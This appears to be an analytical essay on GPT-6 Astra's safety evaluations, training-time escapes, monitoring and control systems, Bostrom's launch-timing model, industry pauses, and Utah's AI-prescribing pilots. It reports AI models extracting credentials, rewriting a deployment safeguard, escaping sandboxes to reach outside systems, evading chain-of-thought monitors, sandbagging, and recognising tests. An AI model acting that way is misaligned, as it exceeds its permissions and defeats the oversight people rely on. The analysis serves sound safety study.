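The bottom row comes from the most realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks could expect about 630 flags. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read workplace messages.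 In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face breach. It gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. Astra solved the assigned exercise only 1.3% of the time, so it had many chances to cheat, but it never attacked the planted target.

OpenAI has given inconsistent figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. *Path to Astra* reports that the model went after the forbidden target in 56% of runs, while OpenAI's launch post, published two days later, gives 48%. The system card gives 55.4%, measured with the model set to reason for as long as possible. Different settings may account for the gap, but OpenAI did not explain it. The improvement is very large on any of the three figures, but an eight-point spread in a headline safety result is a reason not to rely on the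 exact number.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own test, giving Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took harmful action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, that fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it might behave better in a real setting. The difference still suggests that Astra is much better at obeying a stated limit than at inferring one, and users can't list every limit in advance.

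### Safeguards and access

The main safeguard around the model is a monitor that can stop it. In the version OpenAI built for research, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine its reasoning and actions more closely. The most serious alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

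OpenAI tested this system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face breach. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used on its public products in July would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had much of the technology it needed but had not applied it to its own research.

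Astra's public release came with a similar monitor, which can automatically halt an agent. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. In software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

OpenAI also restricted access to Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. These rules protect the public even if the model's training fails, but they don't stop an ordinary customer's agent from overstepping its task.

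### What OpenAI had not solved

Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models like Astra write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor checks those steps for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it occasionally completed a sabotage task. It could also do much more than its predecessor without writing any reasoning, so a monitor could check only its actions. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, but had not worked out why.

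Astra produced these results under instruction, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Astra still seemed to have difficulty concealing what it was doing on complex tasks. But OpenAI wrote that if later models showed a similar decline, it would soon be far less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI described Astra's better alignment as the first line of defence and monitoring as the second. But the evidence for better alignment comes from tests, and Astra often recognised that it might be in one. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to examine a near-final version. At a high reasoning setting, it found remarks about possibly being tested in 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness of testing and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour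 it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that some of the apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

OpenAI partly answered this concern by excluding the replayed coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, and Astra had become better at controlling what it writes.

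OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might stop long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. These interruptions would make an agent less reliable for a firm that leaves it to prepare tax returns overnight, and the model's own success rate wouldn't include them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to The Stack, OpenAI announced the release about 24 hours later.

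### The September pause and the new rules

On 20 September, 17 days after the release, another research model reached the internet during training, although it was supposed to have no live access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet.

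The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and the staff were unsure whether it was meant to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The longest delay was therefore in the response, and improving the model would not have shortened it.

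Training restarted on 1 October with no live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI has not said what would justify reconnecting them. The company had also used its own agents to attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access.

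OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) turns these repairs into a standing procedure. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure of a model's alignment. Containment has to loosen once staff and customers use the model, so safety then depends more on alignment. OpenAI continually tests the research environment by having its strongest models try to escape from it.

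OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop runs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach that decision, and in September much of the delay came before it.

OpenAI also wants a written safety case before any large reinforcement learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to match. The September incident illustrates both the weakness and the value of the method. One of OpenAI's assumptions failed even though it was in the safety case, but because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could see at once which one it was.

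The new rules have already affected releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the safety standards, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

### Weeks of work, or an early release?

The Astra case is strong evidence against premise 4. OpenAI says the model's abilities made new safeguards necessary both during development and before release. This account is unlikely to be just marketing, although calling a product dangerously powerful does advertise it. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and gave up about a fifth of the monitored computing, which would be a large sacrifice for publicity, and the breach at Hugging Face affected a real company.

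People who expect a short deployment gap can fairly cite the 27 days. Most users waited about a month in total, less than the roughly two months between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the first public Fable model. If every general system needed only that much extra time, premise 4 would be false, but its falsity would matter little in practice.

But most of the work happened outside those 27 days. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with every launch since February 2026, and credits Astra's alignment to several long-running projects. The work in August went quickly because so much was already in place. The count also ends at the first limited release, when most defenders still had no access to the model's full abilities.

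The next model may take longer than a month. OpenAI expects Astra's successors to need more work, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Companies also differ. In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

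The argument that the release was premature rests mainly on monitoring, which got weaker just as the model became more dangerous. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They want the criteria for the first level to focus on how well people can monitor the model. It is not obvious that Astra would have met this standard in September, which strengthens the argument that its release was premature.

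However, the September escape involved a research model in training, not the Astra that customers were using. Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, on nearly every alignment test, so keeping customers on Sol would also have carried risks. The preparations look adequate for someone who reads Astra's work before acting on it, but the evidence was thin for an agent with wide permissions and nobody watching, because it consisted largely of good behaviour in tests that the model could often recognise as tests.

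### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Nearly everything known about this work comes from OpenAI. Its posts are good evidence of what it did and when, since many employees and customers could contradict a false date. They are also fairly good evidence of its failures, because a company has little reason to invent a run that wouldn't stop or a model that became harder to monitor.

The favourable results deserve more caution because OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which to publish. Six days after the release, it added a statement to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Its posts can show that safeguards were added, but not that they were the right ones or that they were enough. The framework also leaves that judgement to the company, since OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice of its internal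 safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

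## Whether to pause between capability and deployment

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning the public about the model. Waiting longer would probably have led to better safeguards, but it would also have delayed any benefits. A few months' delay does little harm with an ordinary model, but with a system that might either cure most diseases or kill everyone, a great many people could die if its owners wait or if they hurry. Several writers have tried to calculate how long the owners of such a system should wait.

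The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of AI risk. The paper separates the time until AGI can be deployed from any pause its owners then choose. It draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people.

### A risky operation

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. His paper considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

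Suppose first that the only choice is to launch now or never. The average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40\quad\Rightarrow\quad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

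Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140. The general version of the inequality is

$$x<1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life. The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

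The test uses average life expectancy, so it ignores how the years are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then pass, because average life expectancy would rise to 42 years. Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this in later versions by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. In the simple launch decision, the paper's middle setting for this discount lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

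### How long to wait

The owners could also wait while researchers make the system safer. A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a share *m* of people die each year, that the risk of catastrophe falls at a continuous rate *k*, and that years lived before the launch count for nothing. A person then benefits only by surviving until the launch and through it. If the risk starts at p₀ and the launch comes after *t* years, the chance of this is

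$$e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)$$

When the current risk is *p*, waiting a little longer removes risk at a rate of *kp* and loses people who would have benefited at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*). The owners should launch when the two are equal, which happens at

$$p=\frac{m}{k+m}$$

If *m* is 2.5%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years, and the risk halves every year (*k* = 0.69), the threshold is about 3.5%. A system that starts with a 20% risk takes about 2.5 years to reach it.

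Bostrom's own formula also counts the years before launch, which changes the answer only slightly, to 3.4% and 2.6 years. The table shows the formula's results for other cases.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
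| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If safety progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting is usually pointless. The second column is disturbing because, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, then by the formula the owners should launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

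The answers also depend on how people value the future. In the case with the eight-month wait, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the later centuries lose most of their value and the best wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero.

One assumption pushes the results towards haste. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. For a delay of a few years, the lower figure is the relevant one. In the simplified example, it lengthens the wait from 2.5 years to about 4.2. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the wait grows from five months to about ten years. (The second figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would age during a wait that long.)

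### Whose lives count

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of human extinction rather than against ordinary deaths. The threshold has the same form as in the simplified example, with the yearly risk of extinction in place of *m*. Suppose this risk is 0.1% a year from all causes other than superintelligence. If the launch risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the owners should wait about seven years instead of 2.5, until the launch risk is 0.14%. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait 29 years instead of five months.

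In the first case, people alive today would lose relatively little from the longer wait. Their chance of living until the launch and surviving it falls from 91% to 84%, while the risk of extinction at the launch falls from 3.5% to 0.14%. Someone who puts their own life first but also cares moderately about humanity's future might well prefer to wait the seven years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's calculation leaves out things most people care about, because it counts their well-being but largely ignores their other preferences. He expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't mention.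 And he fears that policymakers will take the paper's conclusions literally, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations to later work. In reply to readers' objections, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as his overall position, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. He added that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about all possible future people. He also argues in the paper that family concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

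These replies are a good defence of writing the paper, but they don't fully answer Häggström. Concern for relatives may cancel out among people who are already alive, but nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue. The paper's findings also make consent more important. Bostrom shows that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable do better to wait. Any single launch date would therefore impose a risk or a delay on people who would have chosen differently.

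### Why the best time to pause may be late

The models so far assume steady safety progress. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into Phase 1, when AGI does not yet exist, and Phase 2, when it exists but its owners have not deployed it. In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system, run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up safety research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

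The table lists the four subphases. The yearly cuts in risk are illustrative figures, and the last column applies the simplified rule to them.

| Subphase | Length and pace | Illustrative yearly cut | Launch if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months, very rapid | 90% | 1.1% |
| 2b | About a year, fast | 50% | 3.5% |
| 2c | Several years, similar to Phase 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2d | Indefinite, very slow | 1% | 71% |

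Suppose that 2a lasts three months and 2b a year, and that the risk starts at 20%. It falls to 11% by the end of 2a and to 5.6% by the end of 2b. The risk stays above the threshold throughout, so waiting is worthwhile. After these 15 months, progress slows, the threshold jumps to 19%, and the owners should launch at once. If the risk had started at 50%, they would pause for the same 15 months and launch with the risk at 14%. The pause ends because further waiting would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile, even though the system may still be very dangerous.

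Bostrom's results, which use more detailed assumptions, follow the same pattern. Across a wide range of cases, the best pause lasts some months or a few years. If people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry through Phase 1 and slow down afterwards, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause would be longer if there were an effective treatment for ageing, since fewer people would die during it, and shorter if the world were more dangerous, for example because weaker AI had spread the ability to make bioweapons.

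Some evidence suggests that having the real system helps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. When Anthropic delayed its next training run and moved staff to security, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. That is fast progress, but on a kind of problem engineers already know how to find and fix. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, or whether the company is any closer to understanding its models' goals.

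The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, doubts that alignment will go so quickly. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. He writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. If the group is right, there would be much less progress in the first two subphases than Bostrom assumes.

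Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more basic objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures, but the first failure of a superintelligent system may leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers can study the system safely only while it is too weak or too confined to take over, and it may behave differently once it has the chance. Studying it for longer might make its owners more confident without making it much safer. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

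Their disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about probabilities. They consider catastrophe almost certain, and if its probability is above 97%, even Bostrom's first inequality rules out a launch. Someone less pessimistic can reply that companies learn from the failures of weaker systems, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. But those lessons help only if they still apply to a system that could defeat humanity.

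### Letting tests decide

In the last version of Bostrom's model, the owners follow a rule for deciding when to launch based on test results, instead of fixing a date in advance. At the start of Phase 2 they don't know how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best rule, they usually launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe initially. If it was very dangerous, repeated failures lead them to wait longer.

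A single test of this kind can be very informative. Before any test, the average of the seven possible risks is 50%. If the system passes once, the higher risks become less likely, and by Bayes' rule the average falls to about 20%, before counting any improvement from safety work. After ten passes in a row, it is about 4%.

All of this assumes that the system behaves in a test as it would after launch. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligent AI could be aware enough of its situation to hide its misalignment. If a system recognises nine in ten of the tests it would otherwise fail, and behaves well in those, one pass lowers the average risk only from 50% to 48%, and ten passes lower it to 35%. Owners who assumed that the system couldn't recognise tests would believe that the risk after ten passes was 4%.

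Current models already suspect that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra often did when Apollo Research examined it, and the UK's AI Security Institute was still reporting the problem in December 2026. Suspicion alone doesn't mean that a model changes its behaviour, so nine in ten is a bad case and not an estimate for any real system. But a developer who can't tell how often suspicion changes a model's behaviour also can't tell how far to trust a pass. Tests built from real work are harder to recognise than artificial ones, so they may be more informative.

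### Danger before release

In Bostrom's model, the system is harmless during the pause, while researchers study it in a laboratory. But in both escapes that OpenAI reported in 2026, the models reached the internet during testing or training. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the Hugging Face breach.

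A developer may also use a new model internally long before customers can. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A model that helps build its successor has access to valuable systems and could influence later models, even if the company never releases it.

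The simplified example can include this danger if we add to *m* the yearly chance, *h*, that the system causes a catastrophe during the pause. If *h* is 5%, the threshold for launching rises from 3.5% to 9.8%, and the best wait falls from 2.5 years to about one. It would be more sensible to lower *h* by confining the system more tightly and using it for less, or to pause before training it at all, than to follow the calculation literally and release a system sooner because it is dangerous to keep. Amodei's proposals for legislation, which Lifland quotes, also try to reduce the danger before release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the government could block either step.

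### Will competitors allow a pause?

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. The leader uses some or all of its head start to take extra precautions, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. This kind of pause needs no new agency to enforce it and is unlikely to become permanent.

Unfortunately, the head starts are short. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six months to a year. A risk of 20% that halves every year falls only to 17% in three months. Even at the very rapid pace assumed above for subphase 2a, it falls only to 11%. A company that pauses alone would therefore usually have to end its pause well before the time that is optimal in the model.

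A longer pause needs cooperation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers the American lead over China large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

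Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden leap once it ended. A temporary pause might also never end, because the people in charge would find a reason to postpone each new launch date. Bostrom offers no probabilities for these outcomes. Several of them, such as a pause that comes too early and makes people less willing to support a later one, are reasons to time a pause carefully more than reasons not to pause.

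### Anthropic's delays in 2026

The closest real example of Bostrom's late pause is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The company held the model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic had already built the system and spent the time on safeguards.

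Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and societies do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. On 30 November he announced further delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay and that it could last longer if safety work fell short. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. The Straits Times reports that the company had pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

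On Bostrom's account, the 14-day wait is better timed than the pretraining delay. The delay comes before the new system exists, when safety progress should be slower, while the wait comes at the start of subphase 2a, when it should be fastest. Alignment and security work are exempt from the wait, according to Tech Trenches, so safety researchers get two weeks with the new model before their colleagues can use it to build the next one. But two weeks is very short even for 2a, which Bostrom expects to last weeks or months.

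Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) made similar estimates for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
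|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | none given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low.

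In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would delay dangerous AI by less than that. The estimates don't measure how much safety work developers would do during a delay, and that work could be valuable even if the delay lasted only days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sharply criticises the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, waiting 14 days for each adds only 84 days. The blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or decide when the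 safety work is finished. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### A delay of many years

The AI Futures Project has proposed a far longer delay. Its July 2026 plan, which Lawfare calls *AI 2040: Plan A*, would postpone superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. He acknowledged that governments would probably not listen.

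By December the group wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. Lifland writes that if China still refused a deal and seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first argument would not apply to a pause that included every country, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

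A rough calculation suggests that, even if only people alive today count, a ten-year delay could raise or lower the expected number of deaths, depending on how fast safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths at once, and that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Launching now would then cause about 1.7 billion expected deaths. During a ten-year wait, about 620 million people would die at the present rate. If safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, it would fall to 7%, and total expected deaths would be about 1.2 billion, roughly half a billion fewer than from launching now. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, the total would be about 1.9 billion, more than from launching now.

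## Law, liability and outside checks

Premise 5 is that institutions can accept a general system without new safeguards. An AI that never made a mistake on a tax return would still have no legal right to sign one and no money to compensate a client. It also couldn't settle doubts about its own accuracy, because anyone who distrusted its returns would distrust its assurances too. Licensing boards and product regulators give permission to act, and courts and insurers make sure someone is held responsible for harm. Auditors gather evidence that doesn't come from the seller, and accident reports allow someone to correct or withdraw the system.

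Medicine relies on law, liability and outside checks, and Utah has spent the past year applying all three to AI programs that prescribe drugs.

### Permission to prescribe

On 5 October 2026 a New York company, Nolla Health, began offering adults in Utah acne prescriptions written by AI. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their face with an app and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks a treatment from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

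Utah normally lets only doctors and some nurses and physician assistants prescribe. The state's AI office can't change that law, but it and the state's professional licensing agency can agree not to enforce it against one company for one described service. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. After three years at most, the law applies again unless the state has changed it. Outside clinicians review each proposal before anyone signs, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times.

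Utah consulted its doctors less carefully on its first agreement of this kind, with Doctronic, whose chatbot began handling renewals of existing prescriptions around the start of 2026. The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members sent a letter of protest. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), declining to suspend the programme. Nolla, by contrast, met the board before getting approval, and a physician whom the board chose oversees the reviews.

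Utah can't waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. So far the agency has mostly not intervened. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that in January the FDA declined to take a position on Doctronic. By July it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

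In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might approve devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the main idea as assessing them somewhat like trainee doctors. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. Its maker would then have to confirm that it worked on real or realistic patients. For a low-risk device, replaying old records might be enough, while a riskier one might need a randomised trial. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. None of these ideas is binding yet. Many such devices run on another company's general model, which that company can change without asking the device maker.

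### Evidence from the first patients

Nolla's agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions each week. After that, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To advance, the company must show that doctors agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions and that the app has not missed any "hard stop" (a reason not to prescribe at all, such as pregnancy), according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

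A hundred patients is a small sample for measuring how often the app misses a hard stop. If ten of them should trigger one and the app catches all ten, the exact version of the rule of three excludes only miss rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. A 26% miss rate may be tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs.

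Doctronic had little evidence at its launch that it could safely renew prescriptions. The company reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. A paper by its own scientists, also based on 500 consultations, reported only 80% agreement on diagnosis, and neither figure measured the safety of renewals.

Utah has since published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. Without review, those renewals would have gone out automatically, though most of them might have done no harm. About three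 months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incident but also had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. But doctors were still approving every renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state had meanwhile lengthened the first stage by requiring 250 renewals within each group of drugs before the company could apply to advance, instead of 250 in total.

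### Who answers for a mistake

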